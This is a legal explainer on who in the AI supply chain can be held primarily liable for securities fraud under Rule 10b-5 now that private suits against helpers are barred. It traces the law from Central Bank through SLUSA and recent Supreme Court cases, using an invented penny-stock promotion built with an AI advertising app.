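# Who in the AI supply chain can be primarily liable for deception when helpers cannot be sued

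## Primary and secondary liability, and the companies behind an AI output

In United States law, a person who deceives someone bears primary liability for the deception, and a person who helps the deceiver bears secondary liability. In many fields the victim can sue both. In securities fraud, meaning deception connected with shares, bonds and other investments, the Supreme Court barred private suits against helpers in *Central Bank* (1994). Criminal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, can still pursue them. An investor who wants compensation under the main federal antifraud rule must therefore show that the defendant committed the fraud rather than helped someone else commit it.

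That is harder to show when an AI system produces the false statement. One company rents out the computers, another trained the model, a third built the app, and a customer typed the request. Any of them may have contributed to the false statement, and some never saw it.

### Committing a fraud and helping with one

Suppose Dana sells a used car and tells the buyer it has done 40,000 miles, knowing it has done 140,000. She has committed fraud and is primarily liable. Lee, a mechanic, had wound back the odometer for her, knowing why she asked, but he never met the buyer. He is an aider and abettor of the fraudulent sale, meaning someone who knowingly gives substantial help to another's wrong. Aiding and abetting is the main form of secondary liability, though a person can also incur it by inducing or controlling the violator. The shop that sold Lee his tools did not know about the fraud and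 is not liable.

If Lee instead stands beside the car and assures the buyer that he has serviced it since it was new and that the mileage is right, he has told a lie of his own. When the buyer acts on it, Lee is primarily liable alongside Dana, even though he lied only to help her.

The same act can make someone primarily liable under one prohibition and only a helper under another. Winding back an odometer is a federal offence in its own right, so Lee is primarily liable for the tampering even if he is only a helper in the sale. The Supreme Court made this point in *Lorenzo v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019) with the example of a man who sells an unregistered gun to a bank robber, who commits the gun offence himself and also aids the robbery.

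The law usually requires a more culpable state of mind for helpers than for primary offenders. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that most ordinary crimes require the offender to have acted knowingly, while aiding and abetting typically requires the helper to have acted with the purpose that the crime succeed. Civil law can be demanding too. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about an anti-terrorism statute, the Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and providing a generic service that bad actors misused did not meet that standard. The securities statute sets a lower standard for the SEC, which can pursue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a violator.

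Secondary liability also needs a primary violator. If Dana believed the odometer, she committed no fraud, and Lee cannot have aided one. The Supreme Court worried about this gap in *Lorenzo*, noting that someone who knowingly passes on a false statement cannot have aided a violation by the person who made it if that person lacked the necessary intent. The gap could matter a good deal for AI output, because the person who publishes a false sentence may not know that it is false.

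### Rule 10b-5 and what a plaintiff must prove

The main antifraud rule is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It applies to "any person" who acts "directly or indirectly". Its text, as the eCFR gives it under *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (the eCFR is the government's online compilation of federal regulations), has three limbs:

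- (a) It is unlawful to employ "any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud".
- (b) It is unlawful to make an untrue statement of a material fact, or to leave out a material fact that the speaker needed to include to keep the statement from misleading.
- (c) It is unlawful to do anything, whether a single act or a regular way of doing business, that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit" on someone.

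All three apply only "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security".

Limb (b) concerns statements, and in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) the Supreme Court held that it covers half-truths but not pure omissions. An advertisement that praises a company's mining rights but leaves out that they expired last year is a half-truth. A company that publishes nothing about its mining rights has not violated limb (b), though some other rule may oblige it to speak. Limb (b) also applies only to whoever "makes" the statement, which since *Janus* (2011) has meant the person with ultimate authority over it. Limbs (a) and (c) do not contain the word "make", and much of the litigation over who is a primary violator has been about how far they extend liability beyond limb (b).

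Congress never wrote a private right to sue into section 10(b). Courts implied one, and in *Stoneridge Investment Partners v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008) the Supreme Court listed what a private plaintiff must typically prove. Separating out materiality, which the Court folds into the first item, the requirements are these:

1. The defendant made a misstatement or a misleading omission, or otherwise deceived. The Court added that "conduct itself can be deceptive", so the plaintiff need not always point to spoken or written words.
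2. The fact was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have thought it important.
3. The defendant acted with scienter, which is an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud or, in most courts, a high degree of recklessness. Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, sees the worst misfit with AI here, since a model can generate deceptive text that no identifiable person intended.
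4. The deception was connected with a purchase or sale of securities.
5. The plaintiff relied on it.
6. The plaintiff lost money, and the deception caused the loss.

To recover from a company in a supporting role, a private plaintiff must prove every element on this list, just as it would against any other defendant. The Court wrote in *Stoneridge* that the conduct of a secondary actor "must satisfy each of the elements."

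The reliance requirement tends to protect companies whose conduct is hidden from the market. The investor must have relied on the defendant's own deception, and an investor can hardly rely on something that nobody disclosed to the market. Courts presume reliance in two situations. The first is when someone who owed the investor a duty to disclose omitted information. The second is when someone made a public statement about a security that trades in an efficient market. The price in such a market reflects public information, so anyone who buys at that price relies indirectly on the statement.

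The SEC has an easier task than private plaintiffs. It must still prove deception, materiality, scienter and the connection with a trade, but *Lorenzo* confirms that it need not show reliance. It also need not prove loss or loss causation. The SEC's *Brief for the Respondent* (2026), filed in *Sripetch v. SEC*, traces that difference to the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, in which Congress put the burden of proving loss causation on plaintiffs "in any private action".

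Until this year, courts disagreed about whether the SEC had to show investor loss to obtain disgorgement, an order that makes a wrongdoer give up its profits. Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026), in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, report that the Supreme Court unanimously ruled on 4 June 2026 that the SEC does not have to show it. Disgorgement orders totaled $10.8 billion, including interest, in fiscal 2025, though a single long-running action accounted for much of that. An order against a software company might be small, because disgorgement takes only the net profit that the defendant itself received from the violation, and an app builder may have received only a monthly subscription from a fraudster. The SEC can also seek civil penalties.

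### From the chip to the public

Lawyers often speak of an AI "supply chain". For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They call an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they think the supply chain as a whole is better understood as a network than as a line. The companies behind a single advertisement, though, do form something like a line.

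The AI supply chain begins with a compute provider, which rents out chips and data centres. A model developer uses them to train a general model, producing a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer may keep the weights and sell access to the model as a service, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A model host stores or runs models that others have developed. An app builder then makes a product for a particular purpose, such as writing advertisements.

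When the user types a request, the app joins it to a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the user normally does not see, and sends both to the model. The model generates text, though separate programs called filters may block some requests or answers. The user reads the draft, perhaps edits it, and posts it on a content platform such as a social network.

| | What it controls | What it can see |
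|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Access to chips and servers; the customer's account | Who the customer is and how much computing it uses; ordinarily not the prompts or answers |
| Model developer | Training and weights; usage rules; for a model it runs itself, also filters and the power to cut a customer off | Requests and answers that pass through its own service, as far as its contracts allow; nothing when others run downloaded weights on their own machines |
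| Model host | Which models it offers; settings and filters on the models it runs | Downloads, if it only stores files; requests and answers, if it runs the model |
| App builder | System prompt, default settings, templates, filters, and how it markets the product | The user's request, the drafts, and often which draft the user picks |
| User | The request, the edits and usually the decision to publish | The finished text and the facts about whatever it advertises; rarely the system prompt |
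| Content platform | Advertising rules, review, targeting, ranking and removal | The finished advertisement, the advertiser's account, clicks and complaints; usually not how the text came about |

These positions are typical, but contracts and technical design change them. Compute providers, for instance, know something about their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they screen customers by the scale of their computing, much as banks check who their clients are. But scale is a poor guide to fraud, because generating a few hundred words of false advertising takes almost no computing.

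App builders have the most influence over how the public encounters a model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) places these user-facing companies at the boundary between AI systems and the public, where they heavily influence how people interpret and use the models. But their control is incomplete. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in system prompts, notes that every organisation in the supply chain can add its own prompt, and that deployers and users will often be unaware of the others. A company may therefore be unable to tell whether a bad answer was caused by its own instructions, someone else's, or a combination of the two. An "app builder" may also be several firms. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a hiring tool that depends on a model for predicting candidate quality, which depends on a text extractor, which in turn depends on software for reading scanned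 pages.

One company can fill several of these positions. OpenAI, as Cen and colleagues note, is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes a business that runs an AI system on its own premises and so acts as its own infrastructure host. A social network that trains a model, builds a writing tool for advertisers and then shows the advertisements is a developer, app builder and content platform. The lawsuits over Meta's AI advertising tools involve a similar combination and test how far Meta is still protected by Section 230, the statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content.

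According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the business that finally uses an AI system may not know its risks because suppliers keep what they know confidential, suppliers do not realise that they created a risk, or the risk appears only when the parts of the system work together. The paper proposes allocating responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that recording a downstream company as the owner of a system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

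Allocating liability according to each company's control and knowledge is sensible policy, but primary liability under Rule 10b-5 does not work that way. A claim against a company fails unless the plaintiff proves every element against it, and the company's control and knowledge count only so far as they help to prove an element.

### An invented case: the penny-stock promotion

Penny stocks are cheap, risky shares that often have no well-developed market, which makes them popular with fraudsters. Ongkaruck Sripetch, the defendant in the disgorgement case, worked with at least 20 penny-stock companies. According to the SEC's brief, he and his associates acquired shares, promoted the companies through intermediaries or his own website, waited for the price to rise and promptly sold. They did not disclose that they had paid for the promotions or that they meant to sell. These and other schemes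 brought in more than $6.6 million.

Suppose a promoter does the same today with an advertising app. He owns two million shares in a lithium exploration company that has no working mine. The app's builder sells it to small businesses of every kind, and the app's system prompt calls for persuasive copy that makes readers click. The app sends requests to a model that a separate developer runs on rented servers. The promoter places the advertisements on a social network. A buyer sees one, keeps a screenshot, buys shares at 30 cents, and loses $8,000 after the promoter sells out. Because the market for the shares is thin, she probably could not rely on the presumption about efficient markets and would have to prove that she saw the advertisement and acted on it.

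In version A, the promoter writes the lie. He types that the company has signed a supply contract with a large carmaker, which he knows to be false, and asks for something punchier. The output has a better headline, shorter sentences and a picture of a car, but the false claim is still his. He reads the result and publishes it.

In version B he enters only the company's name and a link to its website, and asks for "ads that get sign-ups". One of the ten drafts guarantees that investors will double their money in 90 days, though neither his request nor the website mentions any return. The app ranks this draft first because it predicts the most clicks for it, and he publishes it. The example can vary in whether he read the guarantee closely and whether the app's builder had already received complaints about invented returns.

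Version C has no promoter and no advertisement. The lithium company itself puts an AI agent on its website to answer investors' questions without an employee approving each answer. The company has instructed the agent to answer from the company's public filings. The buyer asks whether the company has any debt. The agent says no, but the company owes $3 million, as its latest filing shows. Nobody asked for the false answer, and nobody at the company saw it before the buyer did. She buys the shares that afternoon.

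## 1994 to 2026: how suits against helpers were closed off

By the time the buyer of the lithium shares finds a lawyer, the promoter may have spent her $8,000 or left the country. The app builder, the model developer and the social network can probably still pay. Until 1994 she could have sued such companies in most federal courts for helping the promoter, if they had known about the fraud or been reckless about it. She can no longer bring that claim under Rule 10b-5, even if a company knew about the fraud.

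### Suits against helpers before 1994

The leading early case was *Brennan v. Midwestern United Life Insurance Co.*, which a federal trial court in Indiana decided in 1966. The judge borrowed a rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of tort law (the general law of civil wrongs). Under that rule, a person is liable for harm that someone else causes if he knows that the other's conduct is a breach of duty and gives "substantial assistance or encouragement". The judge called liability for helpers a "logical and natural complement" to an investor's suit under section 10(b).

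In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Bank v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), Justice John Paul Stevens counted eleven federal appeals courts that had considered whether investors could sue aiders and abettors, and all eleven had allowed such suits. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado, required proof that someone had committed a primary violation, that the helper was at least reckless about whether the violation existed, and that the helper had substantially assisted the violator. An investor could meet this test without ever having heard of the helper. Lawyers, accountants and banks therefore risked being sued even when they worked behind the scenes, and they were attractive defendants when the company that sold the securities had gone bankrupt.

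### Central Bank of Denver

The case that ended these suits began with Stetson Hills, a property development in Colorado Springs. A public building authority issued $26 million of bonds in 1986 and 1988 to pay for public improvements there. Central Bank of Denver was the indenture trustee, responsible for looking after the bondholders' interests. The bonds were secured by liens on the land. If the authority stopped paying, the bondholders would have to rely on the land, so they needed to know its value.

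Central Bank asked its own appraiser to review an updated appraisal of the land. He thought the values looked optimistic, given the local property market, and suggested hiring an outside appraiser. The bank exchanged letters with the developer, AmWest, in early 1988 and then agreed to put off the outside review until the end of the year. The 1988 bond sale closed in June. The authority defaulted before the outside appraiser had finished.

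First Interstate Bank and an investor, Jack Naber, had bought $2.1 million of those bonds. They sued the authority, two underwriters (the firms that sold the bonds) and an AmWest director as primary violators, and Central Bank as an aider and abettor. The trial judge ruled for Central Bank without a trial, but the Tenth Circuit reversed. Central Bank knew that buyers were using the appraisal to judge how well the bonds were secured, and the appeals court thought a jury could find that the bank was reckless and that its delay was substantial assistance.

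The Supreme Court redrafted the questions in the appeal so that it would decide whether investors could sue aiders and abettors at all. It held, by five votes to four, that they could not.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, began with the text of section 10(b), which does not contain the words "aid" or "abet". Congress knew how to use those words, since it had passed an aiding-and-abetting statute for all federal crimes in 1909 and added civil versions to particular laws, such as the one regulating meatpackers and stockyards. But it had never passed a general civil version. Kennedy concluded that when Congress lets people sue over a violation, courts should not presume that they may also sue those who helped commit it.

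The investors and the SEC pointed out that section 10(b) applies to anyone who violates it "directly or indirectly". Kennedy found a "basic flaw" in this argument, which is that someone who only helps a violator does not violate the section even indirectly. If Dana, the car seller, has an unsuspecting cousin pass on her lie about the mileage, she deceives the buyer indirectly. A friend who lends her a garage to work on the odometer, knowing why she wants it, only helps her deceive the buyer. The same phrase appears elsewhere in the 1934 Act, for instance in provisions on direct or indirect ownership of stock, where it has nothing to do with helpers.

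Kennedy thought that the text settled the case, but he added a second argument in case it did not. Courts had invented the investor's suit under section 10(b), so he asked how Congress would have designed one in 1934. None of the suits that Congress did create in the securities statutes applies to aiders and abettors, and he saw no reason why Congress would have treated section 10(b) differently. Congress had not overlooked secondary liability, because another section of the 1934 Act makes people who control a violator liable. This second argument is weaker than the one from the text, because it is hard to be confident about how a legislature would have drafted a provision that it never considered.

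The SEC also argued that liability deters professionals from contributing to fraud and helps victims recover their money. Kennedy countered that the rules were unclear and that defendants spent heavily on lawyers and settlements, even in cases that never reached trial. He cited a senator's assertion that in 83 percent of Rule 10b-5 cases the major accounting firms paid $8 in legal fees for every $1 in claims. He added that new and small companies might struggle to find advisers, and that professionals might pass their costs on to clients and so to investors. Kennedy acknowledged policy arguments on the other side, and even wrote that helping a wrongdoer "ought to be actionable in certain instances", but he considered that a choice for Congress.

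Stevens, joined by Justices Blackmun, Souter and Ginsburg, thought the majority was upsetting settled law without good reason. Courts had allowed these suits for decades, Congress had amended the securities laws several times without objecting, and nobody had shown that the suits interfered with how those laws worked. Stevens thought the Court should be as reluctant to "lop off" old rights to sue as it now was to create new ones. He also predicted that if the text of section 10(b) did not cover helpers, the SEC could not pursue them under it either. He thought the same reasoning endangered suits for conspiracy to commit securities fraud, which the section also does not mention.

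Under the majority opinion in *Central Bank*, investors can sue lawyers, accountants and banks only as primary violators. Any of them who "employs a manipulative device or makes a material misstatement (or omission)" can be liable if the investor relied on it and can prove the other elements. The investors in *Central Bank* had conceded that the bank did nothing deceptive itself, so the Court did not have to decide how much a company must do to count as a primary violator. Investors' lawyers then had a strong reason to describe helpers as primary violators, but the Court later made that argument harder to win in *Stoneridge* and *Janus*.

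### The SEC gets its power back

Stevens was right to worry about the SEC, which had told the Court that it brought aiding-and-abetting claims in 15 percent of its civil enforcement proceedings in fiscal 1992. In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress let the SEC bring these claims, but not private investors. The provision, now section 20(e) of the Securities Exchange Act, covers reckless as well as knowing help as it appears in the U.S. Code, and makes the helper liable to the same extent as the violator. Congress also specified that nothing in the 1995 Act created or ratified any implied right to sue, so investors could not use it to revive their own aiding-and-abetting suits.

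The 1995 version covered only people who helped knowingly. Congress added "or recklessly" in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also gave the SEC a matching power under the Securities Act of 1933, the law that governs the first sale of securities to the public. That power is in the U.S. Code section *Liability of controlling persons*. The SEC can therefore now win against a helper by proving much the same things that the Tenth Circuit used to require investors to prove.

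The SEC would still have trouble suing the app's builder over the penny-stock promotion. In version A, the promoter lies about a supply contract, and the app improves his wording. He is a primary violator, and better wording might count as substantial assistance. But the builder sells to all kinds of small businesses and doesn't know whether this one has signed a contract with a carmaker. The SEC would need more evidence, such as emails showing that an employee had learned of the fraud and kept the account open.

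In version B the model invents the guaranteed return. The SEC could argue that the builder was reckless if it had ignored complaints about invented returns. The builder could reply that it knew its product made mistakes, not that a customer was committing fraud. If the promoter published the guarantee without reading it closely, the SEC would first have to show that he was reckless, because aiding liability requires a primary violation.

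### How SLUSA blocks class actions under state law

*Central Bank* interpreted only a federal statute, so an investor could still try suing a helper under state law, and a class action would make such a suit worth bringing. The 1995 Act gave lawyers another reason to prefer state courts by making federal class actions harder to bring. In the findings of the *Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998* (SLUSA), Congress cited evidence that a number of securities class actions had moved from federal to state courts and were frustrating the 1995 reforms.

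SLUSA bars a lawsuit if all of the following are true:

1. It is a "covered class action".
2. A private party brings it.
3. The claim rests on a state's statutes or common law, the law that judges develop case by case.
4. The plaintiffs allege either a misrepresentation or omission of a material fact, or that the defendant used a manipulative or deceptive device.
5. The alleged deception was in connection with the purchase or sale of a "covered security".

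If such a class sues in state court, the defendant can move the case to federal court, which must then dismiss it. The bar applies whether the defendant is a primary violator or a helper. The first half of item 4 does not require the plaintiffs to allege that the defendant made the misrepresentation. SLUSA can therefore bar a class action that accuses an app builder of helping someone else deceive investors.

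The U.S. Code defines a covered class action broadly enough to include any single lawsuit that seeks damages for more than 50 people, if their common questions predominate over individual ones. Courts must ignore differences in individual reliance in that comparison, so plaintiffs cannot escape SLUSA by arguing that each of them saw a different advertisement. A suit by named plaintiffs on behalf of unnamed people in a similar position also qualifies, whatever the number of people.

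Separate lawsuits can together become a covered class action, for example if 60 investors each sue in the same court over the same fraud and the judge combines the suits "for any purpose". A company or pension plan counts as one person, unless someone set it up to take part in the lawsuit. A derivative suit, which shareholders bring on their company's behalf, is not a covered class action.

A covered security is, broadly, one that was listed on a national exchange or issued by a registered investment fund at the time of the alleged deception. Many penny stocks trade outside the exchanges, so a class of people who bought one may be able to sue under state law when a class of buyers of a large listed company's stock could not. One issue in the lawsuits over Meta's AI advertising tools is whether SLUSA bars class claims over AI-made investment advertisements.

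### What survives

After 1998 these routes to a helper remained open:

- The SEC can sue aiders and abettors, and federal prosecutors can charge them under the criminal statute of 1909.
- Investors can sue someone who controls a primary violator.
- Investors can sue under state law on their own or in groups of up to 50. Larger classes can do so if the security is not a covered one.
- State securities regulators can investigate and bring enforcement actions. States, their subdivisions and their pension plans can also sue over covered securities on their own behalf.

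SLUSA also has some narrower exceptions. One preserves certain class actions under the law of the state where a company is incorporated, such as those over what the company tells its shareholders about how to vote. Another preserves suits to enforce an agreement between a bond issuer and its indenture trustee, which was Central Bank's role at Stetson Hills. Neither is likely to help someone who bought shares because of an advertisement.

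Control-person liability is the only form of secondary liability on the list that investors can still use under the 1934 Act. Section 20(a) makes anyone who "directly or indirectly" controls a violator jointly and severally liable with that violator, so the victim can collect the whole loss from either. The controlling person has a defence if it acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. The 1933 Act has a similar rule for false registration statements and prospectuses, the documents that companies use to sell new securities. Under that rule, the controlling person has a defence if it did not know the facts that made the other person liable and had no reasonable grounds to believe they existed.

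Both statutes apply only if the defendant controlled the person who broke the law. A model developer can filter its model's output and close a customer's account, but it does not run the customer's business. A court would probably not find that the developer controlled the penny-stock promoter, any more than a phone company controls the people who use its lines.

Parent companies and dominant shareholders are more natural targets. Suppose one investor owns 80 percent of the lithium company in version C and picks its directors. If the company is liable for the false answer about its debt, she may have to pay too, even though she never saw the AI agent. An app builder's parent company could be liable in the same way, but only if the app builder itself violated the Act.

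### Twitter, Cox and Cisco

Since 2023 the Supreme Court has decided three cases in which victims of serious wrongdoing tried to hold a technology company responsible for helping the wrongdoers. None was about fraud, and the companies won all three, though for different reasons.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute that, unlike section 10(b), expressly lets victims sue people who aid and abet certain acts of terrorism. The family alleged that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money, failed to remove it, and recommended its posts to sympathetic users.

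The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies' conduct was not the culpable participation that the law requires. They had treated the Islamic State's supporters much like any other users, and their algorithms recommended its posts in the same way as all other content. The Court did not require a strict link between the help and a particular attack. It also left open claims against companies that provide a routine service in an unusual way or sell something especially dangerous.

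The reasoning in *Taamneh* matters mainly where the law allows suits against helpers. The case does not decide who commits a fraud, or whether investors can sue those who help with one. If a state court allowed a claim for aiding and abetting fraud, an app builder could argue that it gave the promoter the same service it offers everyone else. The SEC would answer a similar argument by pointing to section 20(e), under which recklessness is enough. The facts also differ from *Taamneh*, because an AI advertising app may well have written the false sentence, whereas Twitter did not write the Islamic State's posts.

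The second case was about music piracy. Over two years, a monitoring firm sent Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of subscribers, more than 163,000 notices linking its customers to copyright infringement. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), Sony and other music companies argued that Cox knowingly kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees, while cutting off customers who did not pay their bills. Cox did have a policy against infringement and warned and suspended some users, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A Virginia jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

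On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that contributory infringement, the copyright counterpart of aiding and abetting, requires intent. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a copyright owner can show intent only by proving that the company induced the infringement or provided a service "tailored to that infringement". According to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook*, that means a service with no substantial lawful uses. Internet access has many lawful uses.

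All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, did not accept the majority's limits on secondary liability. According to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), she would have kept an older test that asked whether the defendant had materially contributed to the infringement. (The "material contribution" test under Section 230 is a different rule.) She also thought secondary liability could take forms beyond the two the majority allowed.

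*Cox* fits awkwardly with *Central Bank*. The copyright statute contains no framework for contributory infringement, as Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) points out, and courts developed the doctrine partly by borrowing from patent law. The Court narrowed helpers' liability in copyright but kept it despite this gap in the statute, whereas the same kind of gap in securities law left investors with no claim against helpers.

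*Cox* is a copyright case and does not define deception. It also concerns helpers, and does not protect a company that infringes a copyright itself. If a court applied its approach to fraud, most builders of AI advertising apps would not be liable as helpers, because honest businesses use those apps every day. A builder could still be liable if it induced fraud, for example by advertising its app as a way to pump up penny stocks, or if its app had no honest use and was therefore tailored to fraud.

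The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) alleged that Cisco had offered something much closer to a tailored product. They were members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party outlawed in 1999, and relatives of members who had disappeared. Sotomayor's dissent sets out their account, which the courts had to assume was true because the case had not reached trial. In that account, the party wanted a national system for tracking Falun Gong online, called the Golden Shield, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco's chief executive and other senior executives met Chinese officials to win the work. In its marketing materials in China, the company promised to adapt the system to the campaign against Falun Gong.

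Cisco's engineers, working from the United States, then allegedly built a system that could identify individual Falun Gong users from patterns in their internet activity and monitor them in real time. They later added video surveillance with facial recognition, which helped identify people at protests. According to the plaintiffs, Chinese officials used the system to find, arrest and torture thousands of members. If these allegations are true, Cisco knew who its customer was and what the customer wanted the product for.

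The plaintiffs still lost, on 23 June 2026. Most of their claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that gives federal courts jurisdiction over some suits by foreigners for violations of international law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that courts may no longer create new rights to sue under that statute. The plaintiffs therefore had no right under it to sue for the violations themselves, so they could not sue for aiding and abetting them either.

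One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, in which Congress did create a right to sue. The Act applies to an individual who "subjects" another person to torture, and it does not mention aiding and abetting. Relying on *Central Bank*, Barrett wrote that this silence "is enough to settle the issue."

The plaintiffs replied that someone who knowingly helps a torturer also "subjects" the victim to torture. Barrett found in dictionaries from the early 1990s that the word means causing someone to undergo something. She took that to require a causal connection between the torturer and the victim, whereas aiders and abettors may be one or more steps removed. In her view, the plaintiffs' argument had the same flaw that Kennedy had found in the argument about "directly or indirectly". She accepted that a person who orders torture may be liable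 without carrying it out, but considered that a much narrower kind of liability.

Sotomayor disagreed about the meaning of "subjected". She argued that, in ordinary English, a company that equips a torture chamber has subjected the victim to torture, and so has an informant who tells the torturer about the victim's weaknesses. She also noted that everyone agreed the Act covers commanders who fail to stop their subordinates from torturing people, and said it would be strange to hold them liable but not someone who knowingly supplies the tools.

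Sotomayor also accused the majority of applying a "magic words" test, under which Congress can make helpers liable only by writing "aid" and "abet". She quoted Barrett's own 2023 criticism of judges who impose a "clarity tax" on Congress. Jackson, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, made the same objection and added that the missing words were only one of many considerations in *Central Bank*. But Jackson and Kagan agreed with Barrett that "subjects" does not cover aiding and abetting, so only Sotomayor disagreed with the result.

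Jackson's reading of *Central Bank* is only partly right. Kennedy did discuss history and policy, but he also wrote that the statute's text resolved the case by itself. But after Barrett found that the aiding-and-abetting language was missing, she still asked whether "subjects" could cover helpers. So Congress may still be able to make helpers liable with other language, though a careful drafter would now write "aids and abets" anyway.

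For investors, *Cisco* mostly confirms that *Central Bank* is secure. Barrett treated *Central Bank*'s holding as straightforward, and the three justices who criticised how she used it did not propose overruling it. Her opinion also suggests that courts are unlikely to expand private suits under Rule 10b-5. Courts created those suits, and Barrett wrote that the Court had "virtually eliminated" the practice of creating new kinds of private suit. *Cisco* does not change the definition of a primary violator under Rule 10b-5, or decide whether the company did what the plaintiffs alleged.

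### Claims against helpers under state law

These decisions interpret federal law. Each state decides whether its own common law allows a claim for aiding and abetting fraud, and its courts need not follow the reasoning in *Central Bank* or *Cisco*. State law varied a good deal in 1994. Kennedy's survey in *Central Bank* included a ruling that aiding-and-abetting liability had never existed at common law in Maine. Pennsylvania courts had not yet applied the Restatement's rule, Virginia courts had not expressly recognised it, and the question was new in Montana. One federal appeals court had remarked in 1983 that the common-law precedents were "largely confined to isolated acts of adolescents in rural society."

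Suits against people who aid and abet fraud are better established today in some large commercial states. Courts in New York and California allow victims to bring them, but generally require proof that the helper actually knew about the fraud. State securities statutes may offer another route. When Congress passed the 1934 Act, eleven states already let investors sue people who helped with a fraudulent or illegal sale of securities.

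The knowledge requirement would probably defeat the lithium buyer's claim against the app builder in version A, because nobody there knew the supply contract was invented. If she could prove an employee did know, she would have a real claim in a state that recognises aiding and abetting. But few lawyers would sue a software company over $8,000. Her lawyer would probably want to sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares, and would first check whether the shares were listed on an exchange when the advertisement ran.

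## 1994 to 2011: who makes a false statement

After *Central Bank*, investors' lawyers kept suing the accountants, law firms and banks that had worked on false documents, but now accused them of making the false statements rather than helping with them. Limb (b) of Rule 10b-5 requires that a person "make" a statement, and in 1994 it was unclear whether drafting a document that someone else published counted. The appeals courts disagreed until the Supreme Court decided *Janus* in 2011.

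Suppose the lithium company hires an accountant, Ruth, to draft its quarterly report. She writes that the company has $5 million in the bank, although she knows it has only $500,000. The company publishes the report under its own name, without naming Ruth. If an investor lost money and sued her after 1994, the investor's chances of winning depended on which court heard the case.

### Three tests for the person who drafts

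Six months after *Central Bank*, investors had an early success in *In re Software Toolworks Inc. Securities Litigation* (1994), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Software Toolworks made programs for personal computers and Nintendo consoles. It sold shares to the public in July 1990 at $18.50 each, raising more than $71 million. By October the shares were trading at $5.40, and they fell to $2.375 when the company announced large losses.

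Shortly before the sale, the magazine *Barron's* questioned the company's accounting and the SEC began asking about its prospectus. Toolworks replied with two letters. One quoted a "model" customer contract that guaranteed minimum payments, though none of the company's real contracts did. The other falsely claimed that the company had no preliminary figures for the latest quarter.

Toolworks' auditor, Deloitte & Touche, had worked on both letters. The trial judge had treated this as possible aiding and abetting, a claim that no longer existed by the time of the appeal. But the complaint also alleged that Deloitte was primarily liable, and the Ninth Circuit let that claim go ahead. The first letter mentioned "extensive review and discussions" with Deloitte and referred the SEC to two of its partners, and there was evidence that Deloitte had played a significant part in drafting and editing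 the second. The investors lost a separate claim about quarterly accounts that Deloitte had allegedly enabled the company to issue, because they had pleaded that claim only as aiding and abetting.

This ruling became the leading case for the substantial participation test. *Making a Statement About Private Securities Litigation* (Krueger-Wyman, 2012) quotes a later version from the same court, under which "substantial participation or intricate involvement" in preparing a false statement is enough, even if the participant did not make the statement. Ruth would be liable because she wrote the false figure. But the test looks a lot like the one *Central Bank* had just abolished, which made helpers liable for "substantial assistance". The court explained in a footnote why it treated Deloitte as a primary violator, but did not explain in that footnote how investors could have relied on letters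 addressed to the SEC.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, gave reliance more weight in *Wright v. Ernst & Young LLP* (1998). Ernst & Young had approved a client's figures but had not written them. The client, BT Office Products, announced strong results for the previous year in a January 1996 press release. According to the investors, Ernst & Young had found a problem in one subsidiary's accounts, decided that it was too small to matter, and privately told BT that it could release the figures. By March it was clear that the problem was much worse and that someone had embezzled company money. BT replaced its reported profit of $1.5 million with a loss of $200,000, and its shares lost more than a quarter of their value.

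The press release called the figures "unaudited" and did not mention Ernst & Young. The Second Circuit held that a defendant in a supporting role is liable for a statement only if the public could attribute it to that defendant when it was released, before the investor decided to buy. An investor who has never heard of the accountant relies only on the company's word. The judges also agreed with the trial court that a looser rule would "effectively revive aiding and abetting liability under a different name".

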